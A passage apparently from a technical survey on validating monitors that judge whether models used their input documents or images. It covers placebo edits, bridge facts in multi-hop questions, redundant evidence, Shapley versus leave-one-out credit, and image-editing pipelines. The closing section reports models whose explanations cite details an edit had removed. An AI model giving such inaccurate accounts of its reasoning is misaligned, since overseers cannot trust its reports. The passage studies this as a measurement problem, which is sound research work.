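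Image forensics shows how easily a detector can learn the wrong signal. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to distinguish original photos from photos edited by Nano-Banana, an image model that redraws the whole picture even when it changes one object. One detector, TruFor, reached an AUROC of 0.964 when the originals and the edits had gone through identical processing. The researchers then tested two kinds of hybrid. When they pasted only the changed region into the original photo, TruFor's AUROC was 0.719. When they kept the redrawn photo but undid the edit by restoring the original content in that region, it was 0.824. TruFor therefore detected redrawn photos without the edit more easily than original photos with it. On the same scenes edited by a different image model, its AUROC was 0.412.

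An evidence-use monitor trained on original and edited photos could use the same shortcut as these detectors, even though only the detectors are meant to find edits. The problem may be smaller for text. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that one language model had inserted into peer reviews, and the detectors' performance barely changed on insertions by two other models. However, all three models followed the same procedure, so their insertions may share patterns that detectors can recognize.

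The check is to compare answer-changing edits with placebo edits, not edited inputs with originals. Imagine a monitor that is meant to score how much an edit mattered, but gives 0.9 to every edited page and 0.1 to every original. With answer-changing edits as the positive cases, its AUROC depends entirely on the negatives:

| Negative cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 1 |
| Half originals, half placebo edits | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 |
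| Placebo edits only | 0.5 |

If a test set's negatives include both originals and placebo edits, the score against the placebo edits therefore has to be calculated separately.

The check needs adapting for a monitor that scores how much a single run relied on the page. A model may read 2007 off a reworded page and 2004 off an altered one, and both runs should then score high because the model used the page each time. The altered pages should therefore include cases where the model gave the new date and cases where it gave the old one, and the monitor's scores must distinguish the two. Its score on a reworded page should stay close to its score on the original.

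A monitor may pass the placebo check just by comparing the two pages, so it needs a separate score on the answer-changing edits, as in the earlier example with 100 pairs.

The placebo must also come from the same editing tool, or the monitor can detect the tool rather than the changed fact. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same image model to make both its ordinary and its altered pictures. Repeating the edits with a second tool is a further safeguard. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its object removals on 1,306 scenes with a very different image model, and its main finding held. Edits to a model's hidden states also need placebos. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, takes the size of each control edit from a different pair of clips, because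 a control that matches only the number of altered units can make the measured effect too large.

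## Changing an intermediate fact in multi-step questions

The edits described so far mostly change the fact that answers the question. But many questions need two or more facts, and the document that supplies the first may not contain the answer. A tool that checks whether each document supports the answer would find no support in that document, although the model may need it to work out what to look up next. To test whether a monitor detects this kind of use, the tester has to edit a bridge fact, an intermediate fact that leads to the answer.

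### A two-step question

Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, use the question of where the creator of the Japanese comic *Dragonball* was born. It rests on two linked facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object:

- (Dragonball, creator, Akira Toriyama)
- (Akira Toriyama, born in, Japan)

Suppose a model receives a page about the comic and a page about Toriyama, and the tester changes the creator on the first page to J. K. Rowling. The second page is now about the wrong person. The tester has to add a page about Rowling to supply the chain's new second triple, (J. K. Rowling, born in, United Kingdom), and the correct answer becomes the United Kingdom.

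The edited pages must also agree with each other. The page about Toriyama probably credits him with *Dragonball*, so the tester should delete that credit. It is best to include the pages about both people in both runs, so that only the bridge fact differs. If Rowling's page were the only one with a birthplace, a model could answer "United Kingdom" without reading the page about the comic.

| Creator on the first page | Second fact | Correct answer |
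|---|---|---|
| Akira Toriyama (original) | Toriyama was born in Japan | Japan |
| J. K. Rowling | Rowling was born in the United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Hayao Miyazaki | Miyazaki was born in Japan | Japan |

The Miyazaki edit changes the intermediate fact but not the answer. A model that relies on the first page now reaches Japan through a different person, while a model that ignores the page still answers Japan. Because the final answers match, the tester should also ask for the creator's name or, with an agent, record its next search. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a language model to write such edits. One question is whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument, and the edits change his birthplace to other places that are also far from the monument.

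### How a chain produces its label

*PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) represents a multi-step question as a chain of facts (s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ), in which each object is the next subject, so sᵢ₊₁ = oᵢ. If an edit replaces oᵢ with oᵢ*, the tester looks up the next relation for oᵢ* and continues along the chain to a new answer, oₙ*, which is the normative label.

*MQuAKE* (2023), the best-known source of such chains, takes them from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The chains have two to four steps, and a language model turned each chain into a question. Every edit in the dataset changes the final answer, so testers who want edits that leave it unchanged, like the Miyazaki one, have to add their own.

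A model can give the expected final answer without following the edited chain. Gu and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the right answer through outdated or nonexistent facts, so they also report how often every intermediate answer is correct.

### Editing the text or the weights

*MQuAKE* was made to test methods that change a model's weights. If such a method teaches a model that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. If it doesn't, the method may have stored the fact badly. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested two such methods on questions that require the edited fact and then an unedited one, and accuracy was only about 30 percent on all three models. The paper attributes the failures to storing the new name as an answer to repeat rather than as a fact the model can reason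 from.

These failures are weak evidence of whether a model uses a document in its prompt. Anyone testing an evidence-use monitor can reuse *MQuAKE*'s chains and labels, but should put the edited facts in the documents instead of editing the model's weights.

Some of the labels are wrong, however, because researchers often pool the edits from many cases as if they were all true at once. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while the label of another depends on his real citizenship. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found that such conflicts invalidate the answers to 998 of the 3,000 cases in a popular subset, and released the other 2,002 as a cleaned set. An audit by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, found the same number. Only three cases directly contradict each other, over whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang.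 Far more often, one case edits a fact that another leaves unchanged.

Testing each question with only its own edits removes these conflicts, but it doesn't fix another error. Zhong and colleagues found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, the question omits part of the chain. For example, one chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the question asks only for Mohler's religion. Changing his employer would change the labeled answer but not the correct answer to the question as written, so a model that rightly ignored the edit would be marked wrong.

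### Bridge edits in the prompt

Perhaps the cleanest recent design is in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026). They wrote 250 lookup problems with two to six steps and invented names. For each step, they made a version in which one changed fact leads to a different name. The prompt already contained the facts needed to continue from the new name, so they only had to change that one fact. A program then rederived the expected answers from the finished text and found no errors in 1,000 checks.

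Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied Qwen3-4B's internal activity for the changed fact into a run on the original prompt, and in 83 percent of cases the answer became the one that follows from the altered chain. Copying the activity at the point where the model writes out the intermediate step produced that answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for a random position. Editing the written step produced it in 88.2 percent. They conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on the stated steps. But copying activity at one layer may also understate this dependence, because the model can still get the original name from earlier layers.

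*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) edited more natural documents, taken from MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four steps. A language model replaced every object in the chain with a fictional one and rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match, while the questions stayed the same. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 35.0 to 24.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.1 to 50.9 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Adding false chains that branch off at each step lowered these figures to 19.3 and 47.7 percent, although another table gives 44.3 percent for Gemini.

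Neither model answered any question correctly without the documents, so the correct answers almost certainly came from the documents. But Yun and colleagues also changed the final fact, so a model could find the new answer in the last document without reading the first, which contains the bridge. To label whether a model used a bridge document, the tester has to change only the link in that document.

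Keeping edits small can make it difficult to change an intermediate fact. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) allows only one rewritten sentence per logic puzzle and excludes puzzles that need several coordinated edits. Of its 405 edited pairs, 335 change the last link in the chain, and only 70 come from a search for another link that the answer depends on.

Another choice is whether to supply the second fact or leave it to the model's memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, left it to memory. For example, they told models that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and asked whether it promotes cactus growth. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the expected answer also assumes that expanding deserts help cacti grow,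 and a model could accept the premise and reasonably doubt this assumption. Supplying the second fact removes this ambiguity.

A model can accept a new fact and still reason badly from it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. Instead of inventing facts, they supply true ones that a model has wrong, such as the name of a new prime minister. Models sometimes did worse with these facts than without them, partly because they did not incorporate the facts and partly because they reasoned poorly when they did. Two language models checked the data and judged that only 88 percent of the facts were necessary for their questions, so some of the normative labels are doubtful.

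### Deleting what a search agent reads

The intermediate fact matters most for an agent that chooses its own searches. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent first reads a passage that names the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. It then searches for her name and finds the party.

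Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. After excluding runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations.

They compared two kinds of usefulness. A passage's static usefulness is how much it improves the answer of a model that sees only that passage and the question. Its causal usefulness combines three effects of deleting it:

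- A, the loss in answer quality, from −1 to 1
- Q, the loss in the quality of the next search's results, from −1 to 1
- T, the number of extra turns, from −2 to 3

They rescale each effect to run from 0 to 1 and add the results. A deletion that changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the whole score simplifies to

1.4 + 0.5A + 0.5Q + 0.2T.

A score above 1.4 means that the deletion hurt the agent on balance, but the answer may not be worse. One extra turn with no other effect gives 1.6. A deletion that corrected a wrong answer but added three turns would score 1.5 and also count as harmful, if the next search was as good as it would have been without the deletion.

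| | Deletion hurt the agent | Deletion did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Passage helps on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Passage doesn't help on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The bridge documents in the title are this 35.7 percent. The rank correlation between static and causal usefulness was −0.026, so knowing one barely helped predict the other.

To explain why bridge documents matter, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked at which names and other entities the agent carried into its next query. Entities concentrated in relevant passages appeared in that query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for entities found only in irrelevant passages. This fits the Lingle example but doesn't establish the mechanism, because the comparison doesn't exclude entities already in the question, such as Hawaii, which an agent could repeat without reading anything. The relevant entities in bridge documents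 also carried over slightly less often than those in passages that were useful in both senses (5.1 versus 6.2 percent), although the second group was small.

### How much the deletions reveal

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the 35.7 percent bridge share. Only 3.3 percent of the passages helped on their own, while 36.85 percent of the deletions hurt the agent. If the two measures were unrelated, the bridge share would be 0.967 × 0.3685 = 35.6 percent, close to the observed share. The large share therefore adds no evidence for the finding that the two measures are unrelated.

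The skew also limits how high the correlation can be. Even if deleting every passage that helped on its own had hurt the agent, the correlation between the two yes-or-no labels would have been only 0.24. But deletion hurt the agent in 34 percent of cases where the passage helped on its own and in 37 percent of the others, so there is no sign of even a weak positive relationship. Replacing static usefulness with search-engine scores, which are less skewed, gave a similar result.

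A more serious problem is that the study doesn't report any reruns on unchanged inputs. The agent always chose its most likely next word and ran on identical hardware, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that runs were still only approximately repeatable. Small changes to the prompt can also change what an agent does, whatever the deleted passage contained. The average score was 1.391, slightly below the zero point, so the benefits of deletion roughly canceled out the harms. Random disturbance would also produce this pattern and a correlation near zero.

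Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect such noise to matter little across tens of thousands of observations. That is reasonable for an average but not for the share of scores above a threshold. If noise raises and lowers the scores of irrelevant passages equally often, half of the scores it changes will land above 1.4, however large the sample. Rerunning the same inputs unchanged, and again with irrelevant text deleted, would show how much of the 36.85 percent is noise.

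### Deletion compared with substitution

As with single facts, deletion can miss real use. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions that three recent models had answered correctly and deleted the evidence for one required step. This prevented a correct answer in only 16.6 percent of cases on HotpotQA and 27.4 percent on MuSiQue. Deleting a similar amount of background text barely affected accuracy.

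The MuSiQue figure rose to 94.4 percent when Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 of the questions with invented names and added complete chains leading to wrong answers. On 73 questions examined more closely, new names and rewritten evidence raised the figure from 23.3 to 57.9 percent, and adding the competing chains raised it to 91.3 percent. Memory therefore only partly explains why answers survive deletion. If the documents mention only one museum, a model can answer "which museum?" without using the step that leads to it.

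Substitution gives a more specific result. In the Hawaii example, the tester could replace Linda Lingle's name in the first passage with an invented one. If the invented name appears in the agent's next query, the agent must have taken it from the passage, and the tester doesn't need a composite score to show it. The tester would also have to add a page to the search index that gives the invented governor a different party, and change every other page that calls Lingle the sixth governor.

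Changing a fact everywhere it appears is easier in a generated world than by hand across Wikipedia. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses a program to write articles about fictional people from a set of facts, put the articles in a search index and compute the answers from the same facts. The system was built to train search agents, but a tester could change one fact and regenerate the articles and answers together.

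## When several pieces of evidence support the same answer

Editing one document is a reliable test only if the model cannot find the same fact elsewhere, and real collections often repeat facts. Suppose the assistant in the iPhone example retrieves two pages, A and B, that both give the launch year as 2007. Suppose also that it can't recall the year from memory, which would be a third source. The assistant still answers 2007 if the tester removes only A or only B. If the tester removes both, it answers "I don't know".

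Together, the removals show that the assistant needed at least one of the pages, but not which one it read. The results would be the same whether it took the year from only A, only B, or both. A tester who ran only the two single removals would label both pages unused, although the answer depended entirely on them.

### Overdetermination and the "but for" test

Removing a page is a version of the "but for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. The test fails when an outcome has two causes that would each have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the example of a dry forest where lightning strikes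 and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have burned it down. The fire would have happened without the lightning and also without the match, so by this test, neither caused it.

One remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes in the work of the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is to hold the other cause fixed as absent. If nobody had dropped a match, the lightning would have made the difference, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. With two pages, this means removing B and then checking whether A makes a difference.

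This remedy can count something as a cause when it wasn't one. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would have made the difference, but his rock never touched the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. Page B may be like Billy's throw, because the assistant would have used it if page A had been missing but actually took the year from A.

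Halpern's definition therefore allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. In the forest example, the cause is then the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of it. In the bottle example, the definition identifies Suzy's throw as the cause, but only if the description of the case includes whether each rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock missed, and if that is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives.

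In a language model, the equivalent of a rock hitting the bottle happens inside the network, and removing pages does not reveal it. A tester could try to copy internal activity between runs, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with reasoning steps, to change page A while keeping what the model took from page B the same. But the tester would first need to know where the model stores what it took from each page, which is much of what a white-box monitor is meant to detect.

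### Dividing the credit between two pages

Many attribution methods give each page a number instead of a yes or no. Let v be 1 if the model gives the answer with a particular set of pages and 0 if it doesn't. A page's leave-one-out credit is the drop in v when the tester removes that page from the full set. Its Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in v when that page is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pages one at a time.

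Two redundant pages, A and B, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first page raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each page therefore has a Shapley value of ½, but its leave-one-out credit is 1 − 1 = 0.

| Case | v with neither, A only, B only, both | Leave-one-out credit (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
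| The model needs both pages | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Only A is relevant | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The Shapley value gives two redundant pages ½ each, but it gives the same scores when the model needs both pages, as with a bridge document and the document it leads to. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases but gives redundant pages no credit. Recording all four values of v is therefore better than recording either score. With redundant pages, neither score identifies the page the model read, because both scores would be the same if the model ignored B whenever A was present.

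Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns against treating retrieved documents as independent, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. Redundancy also matters when credit goes to agents instead of documents. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reference calculation gave three roles 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

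### How often documents repeat a fact

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such repetition is in long documents with charts, tables and images. One of its questions asks for the highest percentage of voters who thought a campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence for the answer, 92 percent. The same figure also appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

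They examined 420 questions from two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc asks about whole PDFs, and MMDocRAG supplies 15 retrieved passages and images with each question. For each fact an answer needs, they listed every location that establishes it on its own. They called a location outside the benchmark's marked evidence a strict copy if it gives the same value for the same thing, and a loose copy if it is less precise, such as "about a third" instead of 33 percent.

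In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5 percent of the usable questions had a strict copy outside the marked evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28 percent had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. Copies were most common in financial reports, where about half the questions had one. They were often in a different format from the marked evidence, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart.

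The annotator was Anthropic's model Claude, which followed a written protocol. Two people then independently checked 60 of the questions without seeing its labels. They agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Both confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had found one, but they also found copies in 4 of the 30 where it had found none. If Claude missed copies at that rate throughout, the true figure for MMLongBench-Doc would be

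0.195 + 0.805 × 2/15 ≈ 0.30.

This correction is rough because it rests on two misses among 15 questions. The researchers developed the protocol on an earlier sample of 60 questions, where the rate was 43 percent, and they could not fully explain the difference. The safest estimate for documents of this kind is probably "at least a fifth."

### Masking one copy and masking them all

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions about a fact that appears in several places:

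- **Region necessity:** does the answer change when the tester removes one location?
- **Fact dependence:** does it change when the tester removes every location that gives the fact?
- **Source attribution:** which location did the model actually read?

Masking one location tests only whether the answer requires that region, while masking every location that contains the fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. When each location is sufficient on its own, no combination of masks can show which one the model used.

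To compare the two kinds of mask, the researchers selected a separate set of 157 facts, 59 of which had known copies. The main inputs had six pages and always included a copy if the fact had one. Three models received page images with gray boxes over the masked lines, and a fourth received text with those lines replaced. The table covers facts that had copies and that the model answered correctly before any masking.

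| Model | Correct answers | Survived masking the marked evidence | Survived masking every known location | Survived the single mask but not the full one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

For 41 to 56 percent of these answers, a test that masked only the marked evidence would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Masking random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10 percent of answers, so damage to the page does not explain the result. The samples are small, and the researchers chose inputs with copies, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. Such inputs are still realistic, because for half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five pages from a standard keyword search included both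 the marked evidence and a copy.

The method also failed a check on two models. Masking a fact that has no copy should usually make the answer wrong, and the researchers had set a limit of 20 percent on answers that stayed correct. The rate was 20.4 percent for InternVL3 and 28.4 percent for GPT-6.1. In most of these cases, the fact was still available elsewhere in the input, for example in a picture. Such leaks let an answer stay correct under both masks, so the last column of the table is too low. They also show that masking every known location does not always remove the fact.

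These results matter for existing methods that rely on single masks, such as EVICT, which masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL had always cited the marked evidence, this rule would have withheld 86 percent of its correct answers to questions with a copy of that evidence.

Masking one element at a time can also distort a test set. The benchmark DocAttriBench labels the element whose removal most disturbs the answer as the correct evidence, and it filters out ambiguous cases. Among questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68 percent of those without a copy but only 37 percent of those with one. They did not have the filtering records, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, such a set would include few of the cases in which removal tests are least reliable, so a monitor would rarely be tested on them.

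### Where leave-one-out fails

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a white-box tool on leave-one-out scores, and it identified human-marked evidence better than those scores did. The tool uses the attention of models that choose among fixed answers without writing text to rank a document's units, such as sentences and table rows. On 3,279 questions with the model Jeff-1.1-Large, people had marked the tool's top-ranked unit as evidence 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for leave-one-out.

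To explain this gap, Cheng and colleagues also ran each question with all the marked units deleted and with only the marked units present. They then sorted the questions into four groups, assigning each to the earliest group it fitted:

1. Deleting a single marked unit lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
2. No single deletion does this, but deleting all the marked units does.
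3. Deleting all the marked units has less effect than that, but the marked units alone preserve the answer, and deleting the whole document changes it. Other parts of the document must therefore contain evidence too.
4. All remaining questions, which are mostly ones the model can answer without the document.

Where a single deletion mattered, *Jevidence* beat leave-one-out by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points on Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other groups, it led by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 points on Gemma.

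This is good evidence that leave-one-out misses relevant passages when evidence is redundant. It isn't evidence that *Jevidence* detects use, because the human marks identify passages that support the answer, whether or not the model used them. Detecting use was not Cheng and colleagues' aim. When the model doesn't need the document, leave-one-out is the method that correctly shows the marked passage made no difference.

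The second group also mixes different kinds of dependence. It would include two redundant sentences, but also two sentences that each lower the probability by 0.03 and together lower it by 0.06. A test set should therefore store the probabilities themselves.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam compared three ways of changing one retrieved passage. They removed it, replaced it with a related passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model reported using and that the dataset listed as necessary. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5 percent of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with the original passages, 28.5 percent after removal, 27.0 percent after replacement and 58.5 percent after duplication.

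Testers can duplicate evidence to create redundancy deliberately and test a monitor. If a model needs a passage to reach its answer, the tester can add a copy and then delete the original. The answer should stay the same, and the monitor should still report that the answer depends on the passage's content. A monitor that reports no dependence makes the same mistake as leave-one-out, which treats a passage as unused when deleting it alone doesn't change the answer.

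Jain and Vedam also tested 51 questions for which the search had retrieved at least two supporting passages. They measured answers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer. On average, removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493, which is more than the sum of the separate effects (0.391).

In 7 of the 51 questions (13.7 percent), removing either piece of evidence alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions asked for the name of a book series, which the model could identify from either of two articles. Jain and Vedam interpret this pattern as joint necessity, but if the model had needed both articles, removing either one would have broken the answer. The pattern is the same as with the two iPhone pages, where either page is enough.

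The interaction is also weaker than it appears from the averages. The joint drop exceeded the larger of the two single drops by only 0.046 on average, so in most questions one removal probably caused nearly all of the joint drop.

### Labels for redundant evidence

The basic unit of a test set should be the fact, not the passage. For each fact that an answer needs, the tester should list its equivalent evidence set, which Yuan and colleagues define as the marked locations plus all strict copies. Recording loose copies separately is also useful, because a model may be able to guess 33 percent from "about a third."

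To test fact dependence, the tester then has to edit the whole set together, and finding the set is harder than editing it. When Yuan and colleagues searched for pages with the same number or phrase, they found 88 percent of the annotated copy pages, but only a quarter of the pages they found were copies, since a figure such as 41 percent can appear with unrelated meanings. Having a model verify each match raised precision to 50 percent but lowered recall to 47 percent. False matches matter even more for substitution than for masking, because changing an unrelated 41 percent introduces a second false fact. People should therefore check the matches, at least in a test set meant for validation.

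To find out which copy a model follows, the tester can make the copies disagree. If page A gives 2004 and page B gives 2005, an answer of 2004 suggests the model followed page A. The tester should also swap the years and the order of the pages, in case the model tends to give one of the years or follow whichever page comes first. With three or more copies, each needs its own value, or the model may follow the majority.

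Most copies of the evidence can support an answer even when most of the sources do not. *GraphEcho* (2026) distinguishes repetition from independent support by starting with one piece of evidence for a claim and one against it. One condition adds four repetitions of the supporting evidence, while another supplies five supporting pieces with distinct origins. Repetition adds no new evidence, so it should not change the verdict, but independent support reasonably could. The tester therefore has to record where each copy came from. Even separate documents may not be independent, since they may rely on the same original.

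As with any substituted fact, conflicting copies yield a label for the edited run only. For the original run, in which the pages agreed, the label for the source often has to be "undetermined", as in two of these four patterns:

| Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Did the answer depend on the pages? | Which page did the model use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | Fails | Yes | Undetermined |
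| Fails | Survives | Fails | Yes | At least A |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes | Both |
| Survives | Survives | Survives | Not shown | Undetermined |

In the last row, the answer may have come from memory or from a copy that the tester missed. "Undetermined" should not count as "not used" in either row. A monitor that names page A as the source may be right, but these removals cannot confirm or refute it.

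## Editing images so that the answer changes or stays the same

Copies of a fact are harder to find in a photograph than in a document, where a text search can locate them. To change a fact in a picture, a tester usually describes the change to an image-editing model, which redraws the picture. The model may fail to make the change or may make other changes too, and either error can produce a wrong label.

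### Three edits to one picture

Suppose a car's front camera photographs a red traffic light in a black housing, with a gray car crossing the intersection. The question is "What color is the traffic light?", and the options are red, yellow and green.

| Edit | Correct answer | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The light turns from red to green | Green | The answer depends on the light |
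| The housing turns from black to gray | Red | Any change to the traffic light upsets the answer |
| The gray car turns blue | Red | Any change to the picture upsets the answer |

The second edit is a placebo edit if it uses the same image model as the first and covers about as much of the picture. The third is a weaker control because it does not change the traffic light.

Even these edits can leave the correct answer ambiguous or unchanged. Red is normally the top lamp and green the bottom one, so recoloring only the lit lamp from red to green puts a green light in the red position. A model that goes by position could then reasonably answer "red". Painting the housing yellow would make "yellow" a defensible answer. If the question were "Should the driver stop?" and a pedestrian were on the crossing, the correct answer would still be "yes" after the light was changed to green.

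### The editing pipeline

In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) started from 5,079 multiple-choice questions and edited thousands of pictures to train a small vision-language model. Their work illustrates the first four of the five steps in a full pipeline for a test set.

1. Choose a question and a new answer. A planning model picked a wrong option that a single local edit could make true. Exactly one option had to be true after the edit, so the planner rejected any edit that would leave two plausible answers. *VisualFLIP* (2026) has a similar rule and drops a question if no minimal edit gives it a definite new answer.
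2. Write the edit instruction. It names the object and its position, describes what the object should become, and lists what must stay the same. The planner could not choose details too small to see or edits that needed a new camera angle.
3. Generate the picture. The image model succeeded in 4,396 of the 5,079 cases (86.6 percent). This took 16.94 hours and cost about 643 yuan (roughly 90 US dollars), or about two cents per picture.
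4. Check that the edit happened and that nothing else changed. A vision-language model compared the two pictures, and 2,959 pairs survived, or 58.3 percent of the original questions.
5. Confirm both answers with people. Annotators should see one picture at a time, without knowing which one is edited or which answer the tester expects.

The last step matters because the automatic check can miss a wrong label. According to Sun and colleagues, the checking model accepts a pair only if the correct answer changes. But in the prompt they print, the model is given the edit instruction without the question or the options, and is told only to score how faithfully the new picture follows the instruction. The rule that exactly one option must be true therefore seems to depend on a prediction the planner made before the edited picture existed.

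*SafetyPairs* (2025) checks edits more directly, using a language model to write roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit. Some are about facts that should have changed, and others are about facts that should not have. The edit passes only if a second model, given the edited image, answers every question as expected. For the traffic light, the questions might be "Is the light green?" and "Is the crossing car gray?"

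Some kinds of edit pass such checks more often than others, so a finished set may contain too few of the edits that conflict most with the patterns a model has learned. When Wang and colleagues edited features such as the number of an animal's legs, the pattern of rejected pictures was consistent with image models being biased toward familiar features, although some pictures were rejected because they were ambiguous or poorly drawn.

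### How edits fail

Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, recorded why their edits failed. They edited 50 street scenes to find out which changes, such as removing graffiti, make a place look safer. A vision-language model accepted an edit only if it met four criteria:

- The picture still showed the same place.
- The change stayed close to its target.
- The result looked realistic.
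- The change was recognizably the one requested.

Of 250 edits, each attempted up to five times, 177 passed. The other 73 all failed the last criterion. Of these, 45 had no visible change at the target, 25 had changes elsewhere and 5 looked unrealistic. Tang and Law have not yet collected human judgments, so these figures depend on the checking model.

The 45 edits with no visible change, 18 percent of the planned edits, would do the most damage in a test set. A model with perfect vision would give the same answer before and after each edit, so without the check, the tester would label it as ignoring the evidence.

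### Editing the evidence that a model cites

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model's own explanation to choose what to edit. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. A language model then extracts up to two visual details that the explanation cites, and an image model alters them one after the other. The vision-language model answers and explains again after each edit.

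Ding and colleagues check the location of each edit by comparing pixels:

1. An object detector and a segmentation model outline the target. The outline, slightly enlarged, is the mask. It comes from the original picture, or from the edited one if the edit adds an object.
2. Software aligns the two pictures, so that a slight shift of the whole scene does not count as a change.
3. The software marks each pixel as changed or unchanged, based on color, edges and local structure.
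4. The edit passes if more than 10 percent of the pixels inside the mask changed and fewer than 30 percent of those outside it did.

An edit that fails the check gets one retry, which fixes about a fifth of the failures, and the rest are excluded. The limits are loose for small objects. If the mask covers 5 percent of the picture, an edit can pass when the changed area inside the mask is only 0.5 percent of the whole picture and the changed area outside it is almost 28.5 percent. Pixel counts also don't show whether a light turned green or blue. Even so, the check agreed with one human annotator on 115 of 128 edits and with the other on 122, while the annotators agreed with each other on 111.

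The test set has 300 pictures with questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. After the first edit, six models gave answers consistent with the new picture in 58 to 71 percent of cases, and consistent explanations in 46 to 62 percent. Models therefore sometimes corrected the answer but still cited a detail that the edit had removed. The main score, which requires both the answer and the explanation to be consistent, ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

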